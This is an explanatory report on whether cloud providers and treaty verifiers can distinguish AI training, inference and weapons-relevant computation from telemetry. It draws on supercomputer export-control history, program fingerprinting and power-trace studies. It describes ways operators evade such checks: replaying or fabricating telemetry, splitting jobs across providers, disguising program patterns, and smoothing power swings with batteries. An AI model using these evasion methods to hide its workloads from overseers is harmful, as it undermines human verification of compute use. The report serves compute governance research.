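# Can Dangerous AI Workloads Be Distinguished from Benign Ones at the Level of Computation?

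## What is to be told apart, and by whom

A cloud provider owns data centres and rents out their computers over the internet. Suppose a customer rents a thousand processors of the kind AI companies use. For three weeks, the provider sees the processors draw nearly their full power and exchange data with one another many times a second. It knows which hardware the customer ordered, for how many hours, and who pays the bill, but it cannot read the customer's code or data. The customer might be building a chatbot, running a finished one for the public, simulating the climate, designing a nerve agent, or searching the software of a foreign power grid for a way in. Much proposed AI regulation depends on whether the provider, or anyone else with only this kind of information, can tell these uses apart.

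Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, sorted what providers know about their customers into layers. Providers routinely collect names, addresses and billing records, and measure the power that a group of machines consumes and the traffic between them. Some also record how busy each processor and its memory are. Providers typically cannot keep or inspect code, data or training settings, because they have designed their services that way.

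The processors in the example are AI chips, designed to quickly multiply the large tables of numbers (matrices) used in machine learning. The most common type is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), a descendant of the chips that draw images in video games. One computer, or node, holds several AI chips, and fast links join many nodes into a cluster, so thousands of chips can share a job. A workload is any job that a chip or group of chips is running.

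An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers called weights. Training is computation that changes the weights, using examples to improve the model's output. Inference is computation that uses the weights without changing them, for instance to answer a user's question. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with a smaller set of data, counts as training because it changes the weights, even if it takes much less computation than the original training.

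AI computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Multiplying a table of a thousand rows and a thousand columns by a list of a thousand numbers takes about two million FLOP, half of them multiplications and half additions. An H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, can perform roughly a million billion (10^15) FLOP per second.

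### Four questions in one

Asking what the customer is doing involves four separate questions, and evidence that settles one may be useless for another.

The hardware alone does not show whether a workload is AI, because AI chips are also good at graphics and scientific simulation. The kind of arithmetic might help. For example, AI programs often use number formats with fewer digits than a physicist would accept. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this a possible sign of AI, but they doubt that it can reliably separate training from inference, since some companies also train large models in low-precision formats. To separate those, they look at whether the values of the weights in memory keep changing, which is closer to the definition of training.

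Rule-makers have cared about the distinction between training and inference because, in the words of *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, "for a time, training compute was where capability was made." Some proposals would restrict large training runs by treaty and leave inference alone, which works only if someone can tell the two apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for rules as fine-tuning grows more powerful and developers get better results by using more computation during inference.

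Heim and colleagues distinguish the class of a workload from its magnitude, the amount of computation it uses. They give the example of a fixed set of chips that a customer could use for one large training run, several small ones, or serving a finished model. The total computation might be identical in all three cases. A provider can use billing records to set an upper limit on that total even if it doesn't know what the chips were doing. "Frontier-scale" describes magnitude, and means that a workload is about as large as the ones behind the most capable models of the day. A law can express this as a number, as a US executive order did between October 2023 and January 2025 when it required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A thousand H200s at full speed would take about three years to reach that threshold.

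The terms "weapons-relevant" and "cyber-offensive" concern the remaining question, what the computation is for. They describe what somebody means to do with the result, and no quantity of FLOP corresponds to them. Computation that can serve both harmful and harmless ends is called dual-use. For example, a drug company could use a model that predicts how poisonous molecules would be to humans to screen a million candidates and discard the most poisonous, while a weapons programme could screen the same million and keep those. The chips perform the same multiplications in both cases, because people choose which molecules to keep after the model has run.

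Providers sometimes have to judge a customer's purpose, and a 2025 case suggests where the evidence comes from. In May, Microsoft (2025) reported on a review of the Israeli military's use of its cloud and AI services. The company had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and had found no evidence that anyone had used the services to target or harm people in Gaza. In August, The Guardian reported that a military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store phone calls gathered by mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened another review, and its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had cut the unit off from certain storage and AI services.

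The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own accounts, internal documents and messages, without opening the customer's files. They found support for parts of the newspaper's story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The two reviews addressed somewhat different questions, so the second does not simply refute the first. But the reviewers seem to have relied on the journalists' account to interpret the usage figures, since a large volume of stored data in the Netherlands is consistent with mass surveillance and with many other things.

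### Tenants and owners

The operator is the party that runs the workload, and the verifier is the party that tries to establish what the workload is. The difficulty of the verifier's job depends heavily on who owns the machines. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) distinguishes two settings.

In one case, the operator is a tenant on a provider's machines and the provider is the verifier. The tenant controls the programs it runs, while the provider controls the hardware, the operating system underneath, and the hypervisor, a layer of software that divides a machine among several tenants. The provider can therefore trust its own telemetry, the readings a chip reports about itself, such as power, temperature and memory use. A tenant with something to hide has to reshape the program to look like another kind of job. It can also spread the job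 over several providers so that none of them sees enough to report. This is called structuring, a term from banking, where criminals break up a large transaction to stay under the reporting limit. Providers could pool their records to catch it, but only if each can recognise what its own share of the work was.

In the other setting, the operator owns the data centre, and the verifier is a regulator or, under a treaty, another state. The operator controls everything, including the software that reads the chips' sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that such an operator could fabricate telemetry, or replay readings from a permitted workload while running a hidden one. So the verifier needs either chips whose reports the operator cannot alter or its own instrument, such as a current probe on the power cable. Using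 its own instrument requires access to the building, and probably a continuing presence there.

When the party being checked is a state, Scher and Thiergart advise a treaty verifier to assume that a cloud's customers may all be working for one actor, even if they look unrelated. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's task into checking that the declared uses of chips comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Undeclared uses could be hidden in known data centres, on capacity that looks idle, or in data centres that the verifier does not know exist. Physical traces can help in the first case. Chip readings cannot reveal an unknown data centre, so the search for those falls mainly to intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and satellite images.

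The two settings can overlap. Google builds data centres for its own AI products, and other leading developers have close financial ties to the companies that host their workloads. Heim and colleagues observe that a provider and a developer with a shared interest in fast progress have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. Such a provider is a weak verifier of its partner, so an outside regulator would do better to treat the two as a single owner.

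### What the operator wants to keep private

A law-abiding operator still has reasons to keep a verifier away from its code and data. If a tenant develops AI, its weights and training methods may be its most valuable assets, and its data may include its users' personal records. The provider also has a reason not to look. Customers put sensitive work on its machines because they trust it to leave that work alone, and it may lose them if it reads their files to check for violations.

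The stakes are higher between states, because an inspector who can read a model's weights can copy the model. Baker and colleagues define confidentiality as protecting models, data and code from unauthorised access, especially theft. Promises of restraint would not count for much, because each side has reason to expect the other to exploit whatever it saw in an inspection. Heim and colleagues note that a 2017 Chinese law obliges citizens and companies to assist the country's intelligence work, and that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

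*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) notes that monitoring is itself dual use. A chip mechanism that lets a government see the largest private training runs could also let it spy on people who use such chips for legitimate purposes. Even a trace that looks innocuous may reveal more than the verifier asked for, since certain kinds of metadata can expose details of the data behind them. A good measurement would give the verifier the answer to its question while revealing very little else.

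### Why ask the computation

Enforcing rules that cover only some uses of a chip requires a way to identify those uses. A verifier could read everything, which operators will resist for the reasons above. It could rely on what operators report, but those reports are least reliable when operators have the most reason to lie. Or a government could restrict the chips themselves, regardless of use. US export controls have largely done this, and Baker and colleagues note that the controls affect benign uses in more than a dozen countries as well as the military uses they target. They argue that if a verifier could establish how a buyer used exported chips, companies could sell more of them without giving up the security objective.

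In the past two years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the US Commerce Department, has written rules that depend on purpose, which no measurement can yet establish. In a policy statement of May 2025, BIS (2025) warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models may require a licence because such models could be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China and certain other countries. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, the requirement applies when there is "knowledge" that somebody will use the model in this way.

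In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* allowed case-by-case approval of H200 chip sales to China. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an exporter must confirm that the chips will not go to weapons-related or military-intelligence uses, and describe how the buyer vets its customers to prevent remote access to the chips for those uses. These checks on paperwork and identity may well deter some buyers, but they do not cover what the chips do once they are running.

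The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, does not depend on what the chips are used for. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had treated renting out computing power as outside its controls since an advisory opinion of 2009. A company that could not buy the chips could therefore often rent time on them in a third country. The new rule narrows that gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The unit is a rating of chip speed. An H200 rates just under 16,000, so the limit is about 750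 H200s. The customer with a thousand chips would be over it if its parent were Chinese, whether it was simulating the climate or designing a nerve agent. A provider can use its order and customer records to check whether the rule applies, but harmless work needs the same licence as dangerous work.

Reuel and colleagues consider it an open research problem whether anyone can do better by looking at the computation. They ask whether workloads can be reliably classified as training, inference or unrelated to AI, for example from patterns in how busy the processors are. They also ask whether the high-level data that providers already collect could reveal that a training run exceeds a compute threshold, or "whether an inference workload involves malicious cyberactivity." The threshold question concerns the class and amount of computation, while the cyberactivity question concerns its purpose.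 Any method would have to keep working as hardware, software and algorithms change, and when customers add noise or break up their jobs to defeat it.

Heim and colleagues had earlier judged it likely that providers could determine the class of a large workload and the amount of compute it uses from data they mostly already have. They thought providers could not determine finer properties, such as what kind of data a customer trained on, without direct access to code and data, unless new hardware features let customers prove such properties without revealing other information. To establish a workload's intended use, they proposed that the provider ask the customer and then check whether the measurements are consistent with the answer.

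## Recognising programs on supercomputers

The US government faced an older version of this problem in the 1980s, when foreign universities and weather services wanted to buy supercomputers, the fastest scientific computers of the day. A machine that could forecast the weather could also simulate the shock wave that detonates a nuclear warhead. American officials decided to ask customers what the machine was for and then check their answers, much the same procedure that Heim and colleagues later proposed for cloud providers.

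### Safeguard plans and the Cray in Delhi

Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, traces the procedure to a 1984 "Supercomputer Safeguard Plan", which covered exports to every country except the United States, Japan and Canada. Buyers had to accept security conditions that officials chose from a list. The Cox Report (1999), a congressional committee's study of how China acquired American technology, counted up to 36 conditions, including daily inspections of usage logs and quarterly audits by an independent consultant.

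A later standard version, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, lists the forbidden uses, including designing nuclear explosives and the missiles to deliver them. The buyer's security staff had to keep two years of logs, inspect programs where necessary, and remove any that broke the terms of the licence. US inspectors could visit at short notice and analyse any program that had run on the machine, so they would not have needed to infer anything from physical traces.

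India found such terms hard to accept. It wanted a supercomputer from the American company Cray to forecast the monsoon, and negotiations lasted more than a year. In December 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* described a tentative agreement whose details were secret. The United States had reportedly dropped its demands for American operators and surprise inspections, which India considered an infringement of its sovereignty.

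The United States also limited what India could buy. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, India had asked for a two-processor Cray XMP-24 but got permission in October 1987 to buy the single-processor XMP-14. A minister assured the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, that the processors in the two models were identical. India's medium-range weather centre, NCMRWF, says the machine was dedicated on 25 March 1989.

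Americans ended up watching the computer, whatever the negotiators had conceded in 1986. Siddhartha's 1996 presentation to Indian manufacturers, *Regimes of Denial and our Required Responses to Them*, mentions conditions on "non-nuclear" use and on-site surveillance by US officials. Martin and Raghuram write in *Fray over Cray* that the machine was under direct US security until 1994.

Some evidence suggests that the arrangement worked. In *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, Auerbach (1993) cites a Times of India report that scientists had tried to use the weather computer for "urgent calculations" on combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and had been turned away. Cray officials offered this as proof that their safeguards were adequate. But these scientists had asked for access, so we can learn little from the episode about whether anyone would have noticed an authorised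 user quietly running a missile calculation.

Any other use of the weather computer in Delhi would have been unusually easy to notice. The Wisconsin Academy Review's *Designing the Third World Bomb* (1990) argued against further exports, but conceded that this machine ran a single program on one kind of data, so an audit could readily detect anything else. Cray's next proposed sale to India was to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, which did rocket research and wanted a machine that its whole faculty could use. According to the article, effective inspection would be impossible there.

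American officials argued over safeguards for the Bangalore machine for two years, until India pulled out in December 1992. By then, Auerbach reports, Indian engineers had linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers to build their own supercomputer, the Param, which India could use in its nuclear programme without outside permission.

### How the checks lapsed

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the US government for Congress, examined how officials enforced the conditions. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that officials' visits to exported computers established where a machine was but not what it was doing. The officials had no specialised computer training, and experts at the Department of Energy's laboratories said it was easy to conceal how a computer was being used. A trained analyst could find out by going through the machine's internal data, but this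 would be costly and intrusive.

Commerce Department officials told GAO that they might have reviewed usage logs in the past but no longer did, and that they had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered the safeguard plans to be the exporter's responsibility. When GAO asked for evidence that buyers had secretly upgraded their machines past the permitted speed, the agencies had none, but this is weak evidence that no upgrades took place because there was so little checking.

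Exporters were not well placed to do the job. Johnston describes how Silicon Graphics, which had bought Cray's supercomputer business, sold several machines without a licence to Chelyabinsk-70, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The company's head said Russian officials had said the machines were for environmental science. The sale became public in February 1997 because Russia's minister of atomic energy boasted about it.

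In Johnston's view, the control system was effective until the mid-to-late 1980s because early supercomputers were large, rare and dependent on prolonged support from the manufacturer, which made it hard to acquire one and use it secretly. If so, the system relied more on the nature of the machines than on logs and audits, which may be why it could not last once ordinary computers caught up.

Regulators measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. In 1993 the US government raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS, and from 1996 it let civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China have machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reported that a machine below the new limit no longer needed a security plan, so officials could approve its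 export to a site that no American could enter. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, put most new desktop computers of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

Buyers could also combine small machines. According to the Cox Report, Los Alamos National Laboratory built Avalon, a computer rated at almost 38,000 MTOPS, from 70 commercially available processors in four days in 1998, for $150,000. Government and industry experts who discussed such clusters in 1997 thought they were less of a threat than their ratings implied, because many problems run poorly on them and rewriting the software could take years. These difficulties would slow down a weapons programme, but they would not help an inspector notice it.

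American developers had been working on technology to replace the inspector. By 1994, according to the Cox Report, this included an operating system that would run only approved programs and a recorder modelled on an aircraft's black box. Another project was auditing software that would search huge activity logs for the few jobs worth a closer look. Such software must be able to recognise programs from the records they leave.

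### Fingerprints in the messages

Scientists apply to supercomputer centres for computing time to carry out a particular project. A centre may later want to check that they are doing that project and that nobody has stolen their password. A program's name is poor evidence of what is running because the user can change it. Peisert (2010), in *Fingerprinting Communication and Computation on HPC Machines*, tried to identify programs by the messages that processors exchange while running them.

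A large scientific program usually divides its problem among many processors. In a weather model, each processor might handle one patch of the atmosphere and repeatedly send the values along the patch's edges to the processors handling the neighbouring patches. A message from one processor to another is called point-to-point, and one that involves a whole group, such as when one processor broadcasts a setting to all the others, is called collective. Many centres already log the number, type and size of these messages, but not their contents, to help users speed up their programs.

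Peisert had logs from 20 runs of nine scientific programs, some with different settings. He trained classifiers on ten of the runs, nearly all of which used 64 processors, and tested them on the other ten, which all used 256. This is a reasonable but very small test of whether a fingerprint still works when the size of the job changes.

At first he described each processor separately, using six measurements such as its ratio of point-to-point to collective messages and the share of other processors it contacted. None of his four classification methods recognised any of the records from Cactus, a program that simulates general relativity, and they misidentified many other records as MHD2D, an equation solver. MHD2D was the only program with a 256-processor run in the training data, and that run supplied four times as many examples as any other, which may explain some of the errors.

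Peisert's explanation was that some processors are more informative than others. The first one typically coordinates the rest, which closely resemble one another, so hundreds of near-identical records outweigh the distinctive one. He tried again with a single summary of each run, combining figures for the first two processors with averages across all of them. Two of the four methods now identified eight of the nine test runs whose program had appeared in training. He counted a run as correct if the method named the right program, even if it got the settings wrong. Three of the nine were runs of the same fusion program, which makes the score a little less impressive.

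When a method misidentified a program, it usually chose one with a similar algorithm. For example, one method mistook fvCAM, which simulates the atmosphere, for Cactus, which simulates gravity. Both programs divide space into a grid and update each cell using the values in the cells around it, so their processors exchange messages for similar reasons.

Peisert and three colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Network-Theoretic Classification of Parallel Computation Patterns* (Whalen, Engle and colleagues, 2012). They used 328 logs from 19 programs and benchmark suites, with varying data, settings and numbers of processors. They compared pairs of runs to determine whether the same program had produced both.

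Their best method compares the mix of message types in two runs. Suppose one processor in the first run makes 15 "send" calls, 20 "receive" calls and 5 calls that make it wait for the others, while its counterpart in the second run makes 18, 19 and 4. A statistical test estimates whether chance could account for the difference. Chance could easily explain this one, because the counts are small, but not the same difference in proportions if the counts were in the thousands. If chance could explain the difference for about half of the processors, the method classifies the two runs as the same program.

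This method correctly matched 92.3% of pairs from the same program and wrongly matched 0.5% of pairs from different programs. A stricter method required the network of messages in one run to fit exactly inside that of the other. It made no false matches but found only 26.6% of the true ones, because the same program can produce different networks when its data change.

At an error rate of 0.5% per comparison, a centre that compared each new job with stored runs of 200 unrelated programs would get about one false match per job, on average. Whalen and colleagues also found that the method failed to recognise general-purpose tools such as Matlab, because their behaviour depends on what the user asks for. They had no examples of Monte Carlo programs, which run many independent random trials and send hardly any messages.

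Neither study tested a user who was trying to hide what they were running. Peisert expected disguise to be possible, but with a large loss of speed. A program that sends unnecessary messages to look like another could run ten times slower, or worse. People use supercomputers for speed, but a spy with a small calculation might accept the delay.

### Miners and password crackers

Centres have also looked for two kinds of unwanted program, cryptocurrency miners and password crackers. A miner earns its owner money by feeding one number after another through a fixed formula until the output meets a target. A password cracker similarly feeds guessed passwords through a formula and compares each output with a stolen, scrambled password. Every guess is independent of the others, so the processors exchange few messages and message logs are of limited use. But a chip that repeats one short calculation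 for hours has a distinctive pattern of activity.

*Taxonomist* (Ates, Tuncer and colleagues, 2018) recognises applications by patterns in the readings that supercomputers collect about their processors, memory and network. It learns the patterns of known applications and labels a job "unknown" if it resembles none of them. In tests on benchmark programs, cryptocurrency miners and more than 50,000 runs from a working supercomputer, its classification was nearly perfect. The "unknown" label could flag a miner that the system had never seen, but it would also flag the new programs that scientists write all the time.

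Researchers at Clemson University and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory did the same for GPUs, which security tools on the host computer often overlook (Zou, Li et al., 2020, *Detecting Anomalous Computation with RNNs on GPU-Accelerated HPC Machines*). They trained a neural network on sequences of GPU measurements, and it separated illicit jobs from authorised ones with over 95% accuracy on three generations of hardware.

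Electricity use alone can be enough to recognise a program. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, measured the power draw of a rack of computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory while it ran scientific benchmarks. They could identify up to 95% of the runs of a particular program, including when other activity added noise. Similar readings are now used to identify AI training.

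These detectors do well partly because no approved project on a research supercomputer involves mining, so recognising a mining program is enough to establish a violation. Elsewhere, the same program may be running on a machine that its owner bought for mining. Similarly, a security company may run a password cracker, with a client's permission, to find employees' weak passwords. The classifier's output would be the same whether or not the use was permitted, so someone would have to check who had permission.

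### Hydrodynamics for wings and warheads

Outsiders can't easily obtain a weapons design program to use as a reference, as they can with a miner. Much of weapons design relies on hydrodynamics, the physics of moving fluids. At the pressures inside an exploding warhead, even metal flows, so designers can treat it as a fluid. A typical program divides the material into cells, then repeatedly updates the density, pressure and velocity in each cell based on the conditions in neighbouring cells.

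The same approach works for air. The Wisconsin Academy Review article notes that designers used it for the hull of a racing yacht and the combustion chamber of the space shuttle's main engine. Embraer, a Brazilian aircraft maker, wanted an American supercomputer. The article points out that the company would be free to calculate airflow around wings and fuselages, and that the calculations for a missile's body and fins are basically the same.

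Whalen and colleagues sort programs into broad classes by their pattern of computation and communication. One class, "structured grids", contains a weather model, a hydrodynamics program and a program that tracks neutrons through matter. They warn that programs within a class may be hard to tell apart. Their best method often told them apart anyway, but only when it already had runs of those programs on file. To recognise a weapons program this way, a verifier would need a log from a real one, and governments guard those closely.

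A weapons designer may not even need a special program, because the difference between a civil calculation and a military one can lie entirely in the input: the shape of the object, the materials, and the tables describing how those materials behave under pressure. Input sometimes affects the messages. Whalen and colleagues show that a program for simulating molecules produced visibly different patterns for different arrangements of molecules, but they treated this variation as a nuisance because they wanted to recognise the program whatever its data. To use the variation as evidence, a verifier would have to know how to tell the patterns of warhead simulations from those of, say, simulations of unusual engines.

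A combination of programs might distinguish warhead simulation from aircraft design, but not reliably from fusion research. A warhead simulation has to follow neutrons and radiation as well as moving material, which aircraft designers have no reason to do but fusion researchers do. According to the Wisconsin article, physicists at Hebrew University in Jerusalem could legitimately use exactly the same hydrodynamics and radiation programs that a designer needs for a hydrogen bomb.

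The size of a job also does not show whether it is weapons work. According to the same article, the Department of Energy once used a Cray to calculate the yield of the Manhattan Project's bomb design in twenty minutes. GAO cites a later department study that found personal computers adequate for the simple designs a new nuclear state is likely to attempt. More advanced weapons need far more computation, but better weather forecasts do too, so a large job could be for either.

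Fingerprinting would therefore have been more useful in Delhi than in Bangalore. The Delhi licence allowed one forecasting program, so a verifier with a few reference runs could have checked whether each new job resembled that program and investigated any that did not. In Bangalore, a missile calculation could have matched the fingerprint of a program that the faculty were allowed to run.

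## How training and inference differ inside a chip

Training a model includes steps that inference leaves out, so the two differ in computation, unlike designing a wing and designing a warhead, which can use the same arithmetic. The additional steps take more computation and memory and change the pattern in which a chip's activity rises and falls. A verifier might therefore be able to recognise training in general, without a reference run of the particular program.

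### One step of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting the next token in existing text. At each of the model's layers, the chip multiplies a table of weights by a list of numbers that represents a token, then passes the result to the next layer. This process, called the forward pass, takes 2 FLOP per weight for each token, because the chip multiplies each weight by one number and adds the product to a running total.

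The program then compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next. In the backward pass, it calculates each weight's gradient, which is how much a small change to that weight would have changed the error. The chip starts at the last layer and works back to the first. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that each layer needs two multiplications of about the same size as the one in the forward pass. One gives the gradients of the layer's weights. The other gives how the error depends on the layer's input, which the chip needs in order to process the preceding layer. The backward pass therefore takes 4 FLOP per weight and token, and the two passes together take 6. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 42 billion FLOP per token.

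These counts leave out attention, the operation in which a model compares each token with the others in the text. Attention requires more computation per token as the text gets longer. According to Wang and colleagues' formula, it adds about 4% to the computation in the forward pass of a typical 7-billion-weight model (32 layers, 4,096 numbers per token) when the text is 1,000 tokens long, and more than doubles that computation at 32,000 tokens.

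After processing a batch of tokens, the program uses the gradients to change all the weights, a step called the optimiser update. Adam, the standard method, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and makes smaller changes to weights whose gradients have been erratic. The update takes roughly a dozen FLOP per weight, however many tokens were in the batch. In Wang and colleagues' default set-up, each chip processes up to 32,768 tokens between updates, which takes almost 200,000 FLOP per weight. The update is therefore a negligible part of the arithmetic, but it moves a lot of data.

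### Arithmetic and memory traffic

Inference needs only the forward pass, which it runs in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip reads the user's prompt. It can process the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token, the chip keeps intermediate results for attention in a cache, which grows by about half a megabyte per token in the 7-billion-weight model above.

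Both phases take 2 FLOP per weight per token, but they run at very different speeds because the chip has to fetch the weights from memory before it can use them. Arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. An H200 can perform 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers and move 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so a program needs an intensity of at least about 206 FLOP per byte to keep the chip's arithmetic circuits fully occupied. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of programs below that threshold, and arithmetic speed limits those above it.

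A 16-bit weight takes two bytes. To generate one token for one user, the chip loads each weight and performs 2 FLOP with it, so the intensity is 1 FLOP per byte. With 7 billion weights, loading takes about 2.9 milliseconds and the arithmetic about 0.014, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. When the chip reads a 1,000-token prompt, it can load each weight once and use it for every token. The intensity rises to about 1,000, and the arithmetic takes 14 milliseconds, much longer than the loading. The forward and backward passes of training also handle many tokens at once, so arithmetic normally limits their speed too.

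Providers can raise the intensity of generation by serving many users together, because one load of the weights then produces a token for each of them. Wang and colleagues found that going from 1 to 256 simultaneous requests reduced the energy per generated token by a factor of 17 to 72. The gain is limited, partly because the chip must also read a separate cache for each user.

The optimiser update, which runs once per training step, has an intensity below 1. For each weight, the chip reads the gradient, the current value and Adam's two averages, then writes back new values. In a standard set-up, it moves about 28 bytes to perform a dozen FLOP. For the 7-billion-weight model, an H200 would need about 40 milliseconds to move the data, and its arithmetic circuits would be mostly idle during that time. The forward and backward passes over 32,768 tokens would take at least 1.4 seconds.

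### What has to fit in memory

Running the 7-billion-weight model takes 14 GB of memory for the weights, plus the cache, and training it takes far more. Developers usually train in mixed precision, in which the chip multiplies 16-bit numbers but also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, because many updates are too small to register in 16 bits. Each weight needs 2 bytes for its 16-bit value, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the 32-bit copy and 8 for Adam's averages. The total is 16 bytes per weight, or 112 GB, eight times what the weights need during inference. Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results that the chip saves during the forward pass for use in the backward pass.

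A verifier cannot reliably identify training by looking for chips with full memories. A server running the same model for 47 users, each with a conversation of 4,000 tokens, would also need about 112 GB unless it compressed the cache. Developers also often split the weights, gradients and optimiser data among many chips during training. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, used software that does this and moves the data to the host computer's memory when the chip doesn't need it. Even without the host's memory, splitting 112 GB among eight chips leaves 14 GB on each, the same as the weights of one copy running inference.

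Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune models, reduces the difference further. It freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small tables alongside each large one. With tables the size Wang and colleagues used, a typical 7-billion-weight model gains about 160 million weights. Only these need gradients and averages, so the total before activations is about 17 GB instead of 112 GB. A variant called QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits each, which reduces the total to about 6 GB, so fine-tuning can take less memory than running the uncompressed model.

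LoRA reduces memory use more than computation. The chip still has to backpropagate through the frozen layers, but it can skip the gradients of their weights, so training takes about 4 FLOP per weight and token instead of 6. The optimiser update is much shorter because it changes only the new weights, and on an H200 it would take about one millisecond instead of 40. Gargiulo and Kulp, who clamped a current probe around the power cable of an H200, note that LoRA's update leaves a shorter trace.

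### The cycle in the power readings

A chip draws more power when its arithmetic circuits are busy than when they are waiting for data, so power readings can show the steps of training. In *POLCA*, Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2023) recorded the power draw of Nvidia A100s, an earlier generation of chips, while they trained three language models. One of the models, RoBERTa, took a second per step. Power dipped slightly in the middle of each step, between the forward and backward passes, and more sharply at the end, when it fell to 75% of the chips' rated power for RoBERTa, 50% for GPT-NeoX and 20%, the level of an idle chip, for Flan-T5.

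Patel and colleagues attributed the large dip to chips waiting for one another before the next step. If so, its depth depends on how a developer organises communication between chips, and the dip might not reflect the optimiser update at all. Gargiulo and Kulp provide better evidence that the update itself produces a dip. They recorded a single chip, which had no others to wait for, and still found a brief, deep dip at the update.

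Slower instruments may miss such a dip. Wang and colleagues read the chips' built-in power sensors ten times a second, and warn that this misses changes shorter than a tenth of a second. They could still see longer patterns across nearly 1,800 fine-tuning runs. The forward pass appears as a short period of high power, and the backward pass as a longer, more variable one. When the program periodically pauses to save a copy of the model, power falls nearly to the level of an idle chip.

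During inference, Patel and colleagues measured a power spike of less than a second at the start of each request, as the chip processed the prompt, followed by a longer, steadier period at lower power as it generated the answer. The spike often exceeded the chip's rated power. *AIMeter* (2025) similarly reports that the power of an A800, a close relative of the A100, peaked almost 90 watts higher during prompt processing than during generation. In a large service, requests reach different machines at different times, so the spikes tend to average out. In a training job, thousands of chips go through the same steps together, so their power swings add up. In a cloud provider's production clusters, Patel and colleagues saw training power change by up to 37.5% of capacity within two seconds, compared to 9% for inference.

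Vercellino and colleagues, at a US national laboratory, found similar power swings on newer hardware. They used LoRA to fine-tune the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model on up to 64 H100 chips. Power fluctuated as the chips alternated between computing and moving data, and the fluctuations grew as the team added machines. The optimiser update probably contributed little, because LoRA makes it very short. The swings more likely came from communication between chips and transfers to and from the host computers.

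Average power distinguishes training from inference much less reliably than variation in power does. In Patel and colleagues' study, the training clusters peaked at 97% of their power capacity and the inference clusters at 79%. Vercellino and colleagues used their measurements to simulate whole data centres and found the reverse. The data centre running training jobs peaked at 73% of its rated power, and the one serving users at 80%. None of the training jobs they had measured kept the chips near their limits, perhaps in part because each chip processed only one example at a time in the Llama runs. A better-tuned job would have drawn more power.

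Inference can also produce a regular power cycle, so a cycle does not prove that a chip is training. Wang and colleagues found one in inference when they kept the number of requests in progress constant. The requests started together and finished at similar times, so new ones replaced them together, and the power rose and fell with each round. Providers can also assign prompt reading and generation to separate chips. A chip that only read long prompts could stay close to its power limit, with no low-power generation phase.

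Training can also draw power irregularly. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator, the program stopped periodically to produce test images, which is inference, and the power draw of 16 machines ranged from 12 to 48 kilowatts. Operators also have an innocent reason to smooth out training's power swings, because large swings strain electrical equipment and the grid. Wang and colleagues mention software, hardware and energy storage as ways to smooth them. A battery between the chips and the grid connection might hide almost all of the cycle from a meter at the edge of the site.

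### Three times the energy per token

Rahman and Tajdari argue that developers cannot completely disguise training as inference. Training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token and inference takes 2, so training needs three times as much energy "for the same number of tokens processed". Developers can move the energy use around or train less, but they cannot eliminate the difference unless they stop changing the weights.

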